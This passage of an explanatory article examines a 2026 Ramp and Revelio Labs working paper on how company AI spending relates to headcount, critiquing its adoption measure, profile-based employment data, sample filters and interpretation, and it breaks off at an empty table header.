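# The Ramp and Revelio Labs study of AI adoption and employment

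## What the study asked and why the answer was uncertain

In *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, published on 30 June 2026, Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens asked what happens to a company's staff numbers after it starts paying for generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. They linked monthly records of AI spending and employment at 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

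The headline finding applies only to high-intensity adopters, the third of adopting firms that spent the most on AI per employee. Averaged over the first 24 months after adoption, these firms had 10.2% more staff than similar firms that had not yet adopted AI, and their entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Low-intensity adopters showed no detectable change. The sample of 21,559 firms included 1,664 high-intensity adopters (about 8%), 3,969 low-intensity adopters, and 15,926 firms that never adopted AI by the study's rule, which requires three months of sustained payments.

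The announcement was less precise. In *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) wrote in bold type that firms adopting AI grow headcount 10.2%, and only afterwards added that the heavy spenders account for all of it. The 10.2% is the estimate for the heavy spenders alone. It is also the difference between two groups of firms, both of which may have been growing.

Ramp processes corporate card and bill payments for businesses, so it can see which of its customers pay AI vendors and how much. Kharazian is its lead economist and Stevens is its director of applied science. Revelio Labs, where Simon is chief economist, collects public online professional profiles and builds employment histories from them. All three authors work for the companies that supplied the data. The paper is a working paper, a draft that economists circulate for comment before a journal's peer review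 is complete. Kharazian wrote in the announcement that the work "is not final" and that the team would update the results as more data came in.

### How to read the estimates

The paper gives its results in log points, which are differences in the natural logarithm of headcount. Logarithms put firms of different sizes on one scale, so growth from 20 people to 22 counts the same as growth from 200 to 220. The percentage change is e raised to the power of the coefficient, minus one. The coefficient for high-intensity adopters is 0.097, and e^0.097 − 1 is 0.102, or 10.2%. The coefficient and the percentage change are close when the coefficient is small, but the gap widens as it grows, and 0.45 log points is a 57% increase.

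Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary across different samples of firms. The headline estimate of 0.097 has a standard error of 0.022. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly 5.5% to 15%. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. Kharazian and colleagues mark significance at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels with one, two and three stars. Their headline estimate is more than four standard errors from zero and gets three stars.

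For low-intensity adopters, the coefficient is −0.006 with a standard error of 0.016, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.7% to a rise of about 2.6%. "No statistically significant change" therefore means that staffing at those firms could have fallen slightly, risen slightly or stayed the same.

A standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If companies that were about to grow anyway are also the ones that buy a lot of AI, the estimate of AI's effect on employment will be biased, and a larger sample will shrink the standard error without removing that bias.

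### Why theory does not settle the sign

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a new technology affects each one. When AI takes over a task, the firm needs fewer hours of labour for the same output. This substitution effect by itself shrinks the payroll. But AI also lowers the cost of production, and if the firm passes some of the saving on through lower prices, customers buy more. The firm then needs workers to produce the extra output, including workers for all the tasks that AI does not do. This is the scale effect.

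The two pull against each other, and a small calculation shows how little it takes to change the winner. Suppose a firm employs 100 people to make 1,000 units a month. AI cuts the labour in each unit by 20%, so the old output now needs 80 people, and the firm lowers its price by 15%. What follows depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price: at an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%, and at an elasticity of 2 by about 2%. If the elasticity ε is constant, the firm's staff changes by the factor

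(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.15)^(−ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Staff needed | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80.0 | −20% |
| 1 | 1,176 | 94.1 | −5.9% |
| 1.37 | 1,250 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,384 | 110.7 | +10.7% |

The technology is the same in every row, and only the customers' response to price differs. If the firm instead keeps its old price and takes the saving as profit, sales do not change and it needs 80 people at any elasticity.

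Most early evidence on generative AI covers only the first step of this calculation. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study of customer-service agents whose resolution rate rose 14% with an AI assistant, and an experiment in which professional writing took 40% less time. Both studies estimate the labour saved per unit, but not how many more units people would then want to buy.

New kinds of work can also add jobs. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always lowers labour's share of the value a business produces and may lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines counteract this, which they call the reinstatement effect. In the example above, a firm facing an elasticity of 1 would return to its old size if it hired six people to check the AI's output or run a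 new product line. But new tasks may not arrive in time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

In earlier waves of automation, machines generally replaced people in routine tasks and made people in non-routine tasks more valuable. Generative AI doesn't fit this pattern, because it can draft text, write code and pull information together, which are non-routine tasks that older machines mostly couldn't do. Kharazian and colleagues rightly conclude that "the theoretical prediction is therefore ambiguous".

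Kharazian favours an explanation for the growth they found that differs slightly from the one based on prices. A small firm may have no engineering or finance team because a team is a fixed cost, which the firm must pay before earning anything from it. If AI lowers the cost of building software or handling administration, the firm can enter lines of business it could not previously afford, and then hire for them. "They can go do more things now," he wrote in the announcement. The paper lists several possible explanations, including faster product development, better sales productivity and automated customer support, but does not determine which is correct.

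Stevens, who co-wrote the study, had already found substitution in Ramp's own data. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) looked at firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before the release of ChatGPT. After the release, those firms adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. They spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. Freelancers are not employees, so a firm could do this and still add staff. In *AI's first substitution*, Kharazian cautioned about this result that "Micro substitution doesn't imply macro job loss." Job growth at individual firms also does not imply job growth overall.

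### Growth at one firm and jobs in the economy

If two rival firms have 100 employees each and one adopts AI, the adopter might win orders from the other and grow to 105 people while the other shrinks to 95. A researcher who compares them would find the adopter 10.5% larger, even though total employment is still 200.

The same problem applies to the elasticities in the table. A single firm that cuts its price can draw customers from its competitors, so its sales respond strongly. When every firm in an industry cuts prices together, sales rise only if people want more of the product. The first firm to adopt AI might therefore match the bottom row, where employment rises 10.7%, while the industry as a whole might match the row where it falls 5.9%.

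Something similar happened with industrial robots in France. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. Hours worked at the adopters rose 10.9% relative to comparable firms. The team also measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters, and found that employment at a firm fell 2.5% where adoption by its competitors was 10 percentage points higher. They estimated that a 20-point rise in adoption lowered industry employment by 3.2%, with gains at the adopters adding 0.7% and losses at competitors subtracting 3.9%. Acemoglu told MIT News, in *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle*, that adopters were adding staff only because "they're expanding at the expense of their competitors".

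The similarity between the French adopters' 10.9% and the 10.2% in the Ramp and Revelio study is a coincidence, and the French result is not a forecast for AI. The robot buyers were large, making up 1% of firms but about a fifth of manufacturing employment. The high-intensity AI adopters average 27 people, so they may have little effect on their rivals. The French calculation also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity in one industry creates in others. It does show that adopting firms can make double-digit gains in employment while employment across their industry falls.

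Kharazian and colleagues did not estimate how AI adoption affects an adopter's competitors. They fault studies of single AI deployments because these "cannot address equilibrium employment adjustments across firms and occupations", and their own design has the same limit, at least for the economy as a whole. The announcement says that AI is not killing jobs, "At least not in the overall sense", but a comparison between firms cannot measure the overall effect on jobs.

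### Exposure scores and the missing adoption data

The French team could identify which firms had bought robots because the purchases appeared in customs declarations, suppliers' client lists, and depreciation claims in tax files. Firms adopt generative AI through software subscriptions and metered access to models, which standard economic datasets do not record. Because researchers studying AI and employment could not tell which firms had adopted it, they used data on people's occupations and estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could do. These estimates are called exposure scores.

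The most widely used scores of occupations' exposure to AI come from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They started from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without loss of quality. Adding up the task ratings gives each occupation a score. By this measure, about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

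A high exposure score means that AI could speed up much of the work in a job. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. The substitution and scale effects leave open whether faster work means fewer workers. The scores also depend heavily on what the raters assume about software. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own, but up to 49% have half or more exposed when other generative models and supporting tools are included.

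Researchers can use these scores to compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared. A Stanford team did this with payroll records and found that employment had declined among young workers in the most exposed jobs. The approach is attractive because it needs no data on who bought AI, but without that data, two accounting firms with identical staff get identical scores even if one uses AI for its work every day and the other has banned it.

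The scores also differ from one another. Kharazian and colleagues point to a comparison of seven measures in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), policy research also still relies on scores from 2023, although the models have advanced since then. Some researchers have turned to records of what people actually use AI for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, while one index based on use of the Claude model found meaningful use in 33%. However, usage data understate what AI can do wherever organisations are slow to adopt it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes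 between what workers are doing and what they could be doing.

Exposure scores still have some value. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Bharat Chandar (2025) argues that the 2023 scores correlate closely with later use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that randomly assigned scores would not predict changes in employment. He is one of the economists behind the Stanford payroll study, so he has a stake in the matter, but his argument is fair. It supports using the scores to rank occupations, but not to distinguish firms that use AI from those that don't.

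Chandar listed better data on firms' AI adoption among the field's needs. He wanted a continuous measure of how much AI a firm uses, and suggested counting tokens (the units of text that models process), users or conversations. He had already discussed Ramp's index of AI subscriptions, and added that "business spend data seems promising as well." Kharazian wrote in the announcement that a Stanford text had called such data the ideal dataset. That text is probably Chandar's, but "ideal" is much stronger than "promising". Chandar thought an experiment would be even better, such as an AI company offering subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms. Spending records show which firms bought AI and when, but those firms decided for themselves whether to buy it.

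## Measuring AI adoption from company payments

Ramp records the date, amount and merchant for each card or bill payment a customer makes. It often has the line items too, because customers upload receipts and invoices and Ramp's software extracts the text. Line items help identify AI spending when a merchant sells many things, since one invoice from a large technology company might cover email, storage and a language model.

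Kharazian and colleagues took their definition of AI spending from the Ramp AI Index, which measures each month how many of Ramp's customers pay for AI and how much they spend. The definition covers language models, coding agents (programs that write and change software with some independence), AI search and research tools, and image and video generators. It also covers what software developers buy to run AI themselves: tokens bought through an API, which lets one program call another; time on rented GPUs, the chips that run most AI models; and inference services, which run a model for the customer.

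The definition therefore mixes companies that buy AI for their staff with companies that buy it as an input to their products. The study counts a law firm's chat subscriptions as AI spending, along with the tokens a start-up buys to run the AI transcription app it sells. The start-up can have high AI spending per employee even if its own staff hardly use AI.

### From payments to an adoption date

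The authors add up each firm's AI payments by month. If AI(t) is one firm's total in month t, its adoption month G is

G = min { t : AI(t) ≥ 100, AI(t+1) ≥ 100, AI(t+2) ≥ 100 }

G is the first month of the firm's earliest run of three consecutive months in which it pays at least $100 each month. The firm counts as an adopter from then on, even if it stops paying in the fourth month. A firm with no such run is a never-adopter. The rule prevents a firm from counting as an adopter just because an employee tried a tool once and expensed it.

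AI spend per employee is then the average monthly payment over those three months, divided by headcount (HC) in the month before adoption, which the authors estimate from online profiles:

AI spend per employee = (AI(G) + AI(G+1) + AI(G+2)) / (3 × HC(G−1))

Suppose a firm of 30 people pays $60, $150, $240 and $390 for AI in four successive months. The first payment is too little to count as adoption, so the firm's adoption starts in month two. It pays $780 over months two to four, which is $260 per month on average, or $8.67 per employee per month. Hiring after month one does not change this figure.

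The $100 threshold for adoption is the same for firms of every size. A firm with five employees, the study's minimum, must spend at least $20 per employee to count as an adopter, while a firm with 500 needs to spend only 20 cents per employee. High-intensity adopters average 27 employees and low-intensity adopters 193, and the threshold probably accounts for part of that difference.

The $100 line also leaves out a lot of light use. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked AI payments by 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts. Entry-level subscriptions cost $20 to $30 a month, so a firm needs about four or five to reach $100. Three quarters of the small businesses that paid for AI in 2025 spent about $90 a month or less. Many of those businesses have no employees and would be too small for the Ramp study anyway, but a ten-person firm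 with three subscriptions would count as a never-adopter as long as it stayed at three.

Annual billing could cause a similar problem. A firm that pays one $3,000 invoice for a year of AI software and buys nothing else has one month of spending, not the three the rule requires. It would never qualify as an adopter unless Ramp spreads such invoices over the months they cover. The paper's description of the data does not mention this adjustment.

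### Sorting adopters by intensity

By this measure, the high-intensity third of adopters averaged $33.67 a month and the low-intensity two thirds averaged $2.78. The firm in the example, at $8.67, falls between the two. The high-intensity group makes up 29.5% of adopters in the final sample rather than a full third, probably because other sample rules removed some firms after the ranking.

The authors also tried total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors. Total spending is a poor guide to intensity because it mostly reflects size: a firm of 1,000 that pays $5 a head spends more than a firm of 20 that pays $100 a head. They give three reasons for preferring spend per employee:

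- It correlated closely with the purchase of more complex products, such as coding agents and API access, as opposed to simple chat subscriptions.
- It uses only the first three months, and so avoids sorting firms by what they spent later, which could depend on how much they had grown. Spending in those months also correlated closely with spending two years on.
- It divides by headcount from before adoption, which AI cannot yet have affected, and this makes firms of different sizes comparable.

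These reasons are sensible, and none of them refers to the employment results. But the authors give no figures for either correlation where they explain the choice, and the paper's tables contain no headcount results for the measures they rejected. It would be useful to know whether firms with many AI vendors also grew. Dividing by headcount can also introduce error. If the profiles undercount a firm's staff before adoption, the firm will appear to spend more per employee than it does.

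### Why estimates of adoption range from 17% to 78%

The official US estimate of business AI adoption comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with recent results in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Ramp has published its own adoption rate since 2025, and Kharazian argued in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the official figure was far too low.

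| Source | Period | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Dec 2025 – May 2026 | Firm reports using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| JPMorganChase, small firms with employees | Dec 2025 | Firm has ever paid for an AI service | 26.1% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, final sample | To Feb 2026 | Firm has paid at least $100 a month for three months running | 26.1% |
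| Ramp, all customers | Dec 2025 | Firm paid any amount for AI that month | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | Executive picks at least one AI technology from a list | 69% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US only | Nov 2025 | The same | 78% |

Yotzov and colleagues weighted the US answers by employment, so the 78% estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, not the share of firms that use it. These shares can differ widely. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 210. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, 20% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 73% of the workers. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. They are also more likely to use AI, with 37% reporting it in the Census survey, compared with less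 than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees.

Allen thinks differences in samples and weighting are the biggest reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) puts the Census rate for the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting alone therefore closes only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the surveys word their questions. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so some of the 78% has nothing to do with generative AI. Allen reports that, in the same survey, about 54% of the US workforce is at firms that use language models. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which many people took to exclude office work. When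 it changed the wording in November 2025 to cover any business function, the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The new wording probably explains most of that increase. The same analysis used European data, from a survey that names eight technologies, to project a US rate of 34% for any business purpose, so the new Census question may still miss some use.

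Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests that they may also feel pressure to report using AI. A yes can also reflect very little use. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Ramp attributes its high adoption rate to counting payments instead of asking people. The JPMorganChase figures suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because they also come from payments but are much closer to the Census rate. JPMorganChase counts any firm that has ever paid for AI, a looser test than paying in a particular month, yet it finds a rate of 26.1% among small employers, compared with 46.6% among Ramp's customers. Ramp's customers include larger firms, which explains some of the difference, but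 half of its small business customers were paying for AI in September 2026, so size cannot explain all of it. When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it anticipated the objection that its customers are more likely than other firms to adopt AI, and called it "a fair criticism".

The two 26.1% rates in the table match by chance. The study uses a much stricter test of adoption, and its authors acknowledge that its sample of firms probably leans towards technology and office work. They also excluded firms that adopted AI too soon after their Ramp records began, so the rate in the full linked dataset is higher, and they place it closer to the executive surveys than to the Census. They do not present it as a national estimate. Their analysis depends on knowing when each firm started paying for AI and how much it paid, so uses of AI that Ramp cannot see are a bigger concern than the average rate.

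### AI use that leaves no payment on Ramp

Ramp says its index probably understates adoption because some businesses use free tools and some employees use personal accounts for work. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some of the firms where workers used AI had not formally adopted it. A firm whose staff used only free chatbots throughout the study period would count as a never-adopter. If it instead bought subscriptions partway through, its adoption date would be that of its first qualifying payment, perhaps a year or more after people there began using AI.

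Some AI also comes inside other software, such as the Gemini models Google includes in some plans for Workspace, its package of email and office programs. Ramp found that 4.3% of its customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but warned that it was likely undercounting firms that got Gemini through Workspace at no extra charge.

Ramp's data also leaves out payments made through another card or a bank account. A firm that has paid OpenAI by bank transfer for two years and then moves the bill to Ramp will look like a new adopter. To reduce this error, the study classifies only firms with at least three months of qualifying Ramp records before adoption. This excludes existing AI customers that move all their bills to Ramp when they join, but not those that move them gradually.

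All of these errors count AI users as not-yet adopters. If AI changes staffing, the study will tend to understate the change, because the two groups will look more alike than they should. This assumes that the hidden users are otherwise similar to the other firms in the not-yet group, which nobody can check from payment data.

Payments also measure purchases rather than use. A company can buy 50 seats that nobody opens, or its staff can use a product far more while the subscription price stays the same. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of messages, active users and tokens from ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. Firms that had adopted it by June 2025 were generating nearly four times as much output with it by March 2026. Such records measure use directly, but only for one product. A company that uses a competitor's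 model instead counts as a non-adopter, whereas Ramp can see payments to any vendor.

### How much is $33.67?

The high-intensity adopters did not spend much by 2026 standards. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median customer that paid for AI in June 2026 spent $11.38 per employee a month, while the top 10% spent $611 and the top 1% spent $7,449. The study's high-intensity average is about three times that median and about one eighteenth of the top 10% figure. By September, the median had risen to $15.70 and the top 1% figure to $9,567.53.

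The comparison is rough. The $33.67 covers only a firm's first three months as an adopter, which for many firms fell in 2023 or 2024, while the June figures include companies that had been buying AI for years. The index also counts payments too small to qualify under the study's rule. Still, $33.67 is only slightly more than the price of one basic chat subscription per employee. Most high-intensity adopters probably spent less, since a few very large bills can raise this average.

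At this rate, a firm of 27 people would spend about $900 a month on AI. The average salary at these firms was $125,683, so AI spending was about 0.3% of pay. Kharazian and colleagues describe the high-intensity group as making "sustained, material investments" that likely went beyond chat subscriptions. The average budget was small, though some firms may well have bought expensive tools for a few engineers and nothing for everyone else.

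A survey of executives in March 2026 suggests that Ramp's median is fairly close to typical for firms in general. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, found that more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or under $17 a month, even counting hardware, training and IT support. The top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800, or $233 a month. A firm spending $33.67 per employee a month, or $404 a year, would be above the middle of that distribution but well below the top 10%.

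The amount of AI a dollar buys changes over time. Over the four weeks to late October 2026, a sample of Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 8.9% and their token use by 37.1%. The study ranks firms on the same dollar scale regardless of the year they adopted AI, so two firms with the same AI spend per employee may have bought very different amounts of AI.

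## Counting workers from online profiles and matching the two datasets

Ramp can see what its customers buy, but not how many people they employ, so the staff numbers come from Revelio Labs' data on profiles from LinkedIn and similar sites, where people list their employers, job titles, locations and dates. Someone whose profile shows a job at a company from March 2023 to May 2025 counts towards its headcount for that period. Kharazian and colleagues added up these records to get a monthly headcount for each firm, in total and by role, education and seniority.

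### From profiles to headcount

Revelio Labs describes its procedure in *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), a guide to its monthly national employment estimates, and in *Methodologies*, which documents its commercial data. It first removes profiles that look fake and merges duplicates. It then matches different names for the same employer, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America". To assign an occupation, software compares the job title, description and listed skills with the occupations in O\*NET and picks the closest. Revelio also predicts salaries with a model trained on visa applications, job postings and self-reported pay. The average salary of $125,683 at high-intensity adopters therefore comes from this model, not from payroll records.

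The national series uses about 104 million profiles, or roughly 65% of the US workforce. Office workers, large firms and cities are over-represented. To correct for this, Revelio weights each profile by the inverse of the estimated chance that someone in that occupation and place has one:

estimated headcount = sum of 1 / p over all visible staff

In Revelio's example, 90% of engineers in California have a profile (p = 0.9), so each profile counts as about 1.1 engineers. Only 25% of nurses in Vermont have one, so each profile counts as 4 nurses. 18 engineer profiles and 5 nurse profiles therefore each give an estimate of 20 workers. One more profile adds about 1 to the engineer estimate but 4 to the nurse estimate, so headcounts are much noisier where few people have profiles, which includes most manual and service work.

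A wrong weight does not necessarily distort growth. If only half of a firm's staff ever have profiles, growth from 20 people to 22 appears as growth from 10 to 11, which is also 10%. A change in the share of staff with profiles would be a bigger problem. If that share rose from 80% to 88% at firms that had adopted AI and stayed the same elsewhere, the adopters would appear to have grown 10% even if their headcount had not changed. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but Kharazian and colleagues report no test for it.

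Headcount in these data also differs from the number of people on the payroll. According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, its company figures include contingent workers, such as temporary staff, whom annual reports leave out. The national series excludes freelancers and interns.

### Seniority and education

Revelio gives each person three seniority scores, one based on their current job, one on their career history and one on their age. It averages the scores and sorts the result into seven levels, which Kharazian and colleagues group into bands.

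| Level | Revelio's examples | Band in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | Accounting intern, paralegal | Entry-level |
| 2. Junior | Bookkeeper, junior software tester | Entry-level |
| 3. Associate | Senior tax accountant, attorney | Non-entry |
| 4. Manager | Account manager, lead lawyer | Non-entry and manager-plus |
| 5. Director | Head of legal, vice-president of network engineering | Non-entry and manager-plus |
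| 6. Executive | Managing director, law firm partner | Non-entry and manager-plus |
| 7. Senior executive | Chief executive, chief financial officer | Non-entry and manager-plus |

The entry-level band is broad, covering 50.4% of staff at firms that never adopted AI and 42.1% at firms that did. It includes bookkeepers and paralegals who may have years of experience, so growth in entry-level headcount does not necessarily mean more jobs for new graduates.

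Education is harder to measure because many people leave their degrees off their profiles. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used Revelio data to study coding assistants at large companies. The degree level was missing for 35% to 44% of the technical jobs in their records.

People also edit their past jobs. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Simon, found in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* that 19.7% of established US users had changed the title or description of a job they had already left. The share was 38.1% among people under 30 and nearly a third in technology and information. These edits can change a firm's recorded mix of past roles, but not its total headcount. Someone who renames an old "junior developer" job "software developer" may lower a former employer's entry-level count for those years. The typical edit came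 more than four years after the person left, so many edits to jobs from the study period have probably not happened yet.

### Late updates and the February 2026 cut-off

People are often slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off. Revelio also revisits profiles only periodically, with a median gap of 58 days in the data that Bloom and colleagues used. To correct for both delays, Revelio compares old snapshots of each company's workforce with later ones, estimates how many arrivals and departures the old ones missed, and adjusts its counts for recent months accordingly.

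Revelio Labs acknowledges that profiles are less likely to record "silent exits" into unemployment, retirement or caregiving. New hires have more reason to update their profiles because they have a job to announce, so the data will probably show growth sooner than job losses. If AI led a firm to lay people off, some of them could remain in its headcount for months. The same error affects the comparison firms, so much of it cancels out unless adopters lay off more people than those firms do.

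Because of these lags, Kharazian and colleagues ended their data in February 2026, four months before they published. The latest months depend most on Revelio's predictions, and stopping earlier gave more people time to update their profiles. The study needs three observed months of AI payments to sort a firm by intensity, so a firm had to adopt AI by December 2025 to enter the low- or high-intensity group.

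Late profile updates distort headcounts more at small firms. At the national coverage rate of 65%, each profile represents about 1.5 people. In a firm of 27, the average size of a high-intensity adopter, one missed departure would inflate headcount by nearly 6%. Random errors like this mostly average out across 1,664 firms, so they make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

An undercount in the month before adoption is more serious because it both inflates AI spend per employee and lowers the baseline for measuring growth. If a firm has 20 staff but the profiles show only 15, the firm is more likely to be placed in the high-intensity group, and it will appear to have grown by a third if the count later returns to 20. But such a rebound would probably come soon after adoption, when the study found almost no growth, so it is unlikely to explain much of the headline result.

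### How accurate are the headcounts?

Kharazian and colleagues write that weighted Revelio measures "closely track benchmark labor market statistics", and they name Revelio Public Labor Statistics as the benchmark. Revelio builds this national series from the same kind of profiles, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the weighted measures are accurate.

Comparisons of the national series with official figures are more informative. Revelio gives its correlation with the monthly job changes published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) as 0.74 in one passage of its methodology and 0.80 in another. In the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, the economist Chen Yeh found a correlation of 0.691 for 2022 to 2025. ADP, a payroll company that publishes a rival estimate, did better:

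| Measure, 2022–2025 | Revelio | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with official monthly change | 0.691 | 0.798 |
| Months with the right direction | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Months within 50% of the official figure | 45.8% | 64.6% |
| Months within 25% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| Months within 10% | 4.2% | 16.7% |

Getting the direction of change right is easy when employment rises in most months. LinkUp, another private source, got it right 93.8% of the time, even though its correlation was only 0.530.

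Private estimates can also contradict each other. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* notes that for September 2025, Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000 jobs and ADP a loss of 32,000. For October 2026, Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) estimated a gain of 26,000, while the revised official figure in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) was 144,000. For November, Revelio estimated a gain of 37,600, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026), while the official figure in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) was a loss of 6,000.

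These misses are tiny relative to total employment. October's gap of 118,000 jobs is about 0.07% of the 159 million jobs in Revelio's national total. The study looks for changes of several percent, which are far easier to detect, but at individual firms, where errors have less chance to cancel out. Revelio also sets its weights using BLS data, so its national totals should roughly match official ones even if its figures for particular companies are poor. For its national series, Revelio compares company headcounts with listed companies' annual reports, but few firms with 27 people publish such reports. A comparison with payroll records from a sample of Ramp's customers would be a much better test, but Kharazian and colleagues do not report one.

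The study does not restrict its sample to white-collar workers, and it includes construction companies, restaurants and farms. Profiles are scarcer in those industries, so their headcounts depend more on Revelio's weights. Dunham (2026), in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, incorrectly wrote that the research covered only white-collar workers.

### Matching Ramp customers to Revelio companies

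Company names are a poor way to join two datasets, because unrelated firms can share a name and one firm can use several. Kharazian and colleagues matched on web domains instead:

1. They gathered each Ramp customer's possible domains from its customer records, from Ramp's system for linking accounts to businesses, and from lists of alternative domains.
2. They looked for a Revelio company with exactly the same domain.
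3. If several Revelio companies shared that domain, they chose one by how similar its name was and by its size.
4. They removed duplicates in both directions, so that each Ramp business had at most one Revelio company and each Revelio company at most one Ramp business.

Requiring an exact domain match should keep false matches rare, but it excludes firms that have no website or have changed domains. The paper does not report what share of Ramp customers were matched or how often a manual check confirmed a match.

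Corporate groups are a likely source of error. By default, Revelio counts subsidiaries as part of their parent company. If one subsidiary uses Ramp but is matched to the whole group, the study divides the subsidiary's AI spending by the group's headcount, and a heavy user can be classified as low-intensity. The default also has an advantage, because it adds acquired companies to the parent's past headcount. Amazon's figures, for example, include Whole Foods staff from years before the 2017 purchase. If the study kept this setting, a firm that bought a competitor would not appear to have hired all the competitor's staff at once.

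### Filters and the final sample

A matched firm still has to pass several filters:

- **Regular spending:** the firm qualifies once it has spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp for six consecutive months. This covers all spending, not just AI, and the firm stays qualified afterwards.
- **Activity in the current month:** a qualified firm enters the data only in months when it spends at least $5,000 and has a weighted headcount of at least five.
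- **History before adoption:** an adopter gets an intensity group only if it adopted AI at least three months after it first qualified.

A firm that begins spending $5,000 a month in January qualifies in June and can enter an intensity group if it adopts AI in September or later. If it adopts in July, the main analysis leaves it out. This rule gives the study some record of each adopter before it bought AI. The monthly filter could introduce bias because it drops firms that shrink below five people.

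Multiplying the number of firms in each group of the final sample by their average headcount gives a rough idea of how many people they employ:

| Group | Firms | Share of firms | Average headcount | Approximate total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-adopters | 15,926 | 73.9% | 103.9 | 1,655,000 |
| Low-intensity adopters | 3,969 | 18.4% | 193.4 | 768,000 |
| High-intensity adopters | 1,664 | 7.7% | 26.7 | 44,000 |

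The totals are approximate because the study counts workers at adopting firms in the month before adoption and workers at never-adopters in December 2024. Still, the firms behind the headline result employed only about 44,000 people, or 1.8% of the workers in the sample.

Kharazian and colleagues describe their sample as a "selected, business-spend-active firm population". It excludes every employer that does not use Ramp, and most of the smallest ones. About 73% of US employers have fewer than ten workers, according to the Richmond Fed, while the median firm in the study that never adopted AI has about 27. Public administration does not appear in the paper's breakdown by sector, which omits sectors with fewer than 100 firms. The sample also lacks many start-ups that bought AI from the beginning, because they had no qualifying months on Ramp before they adopted it. Some of them may have used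 AI to stay very small and others to grow quickly, so it is unclear how including them would change the estimate.

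## Which firms adopt AI and whom they are compared with

Companies that bought AI differed from the others even before they bought it. Kharazian and colleagues recorded each adopter's characteristics in the month before adoption, and each never-adopter's in December 2024.

| | Never-adopters | All adopters | Low-intensity | High-intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
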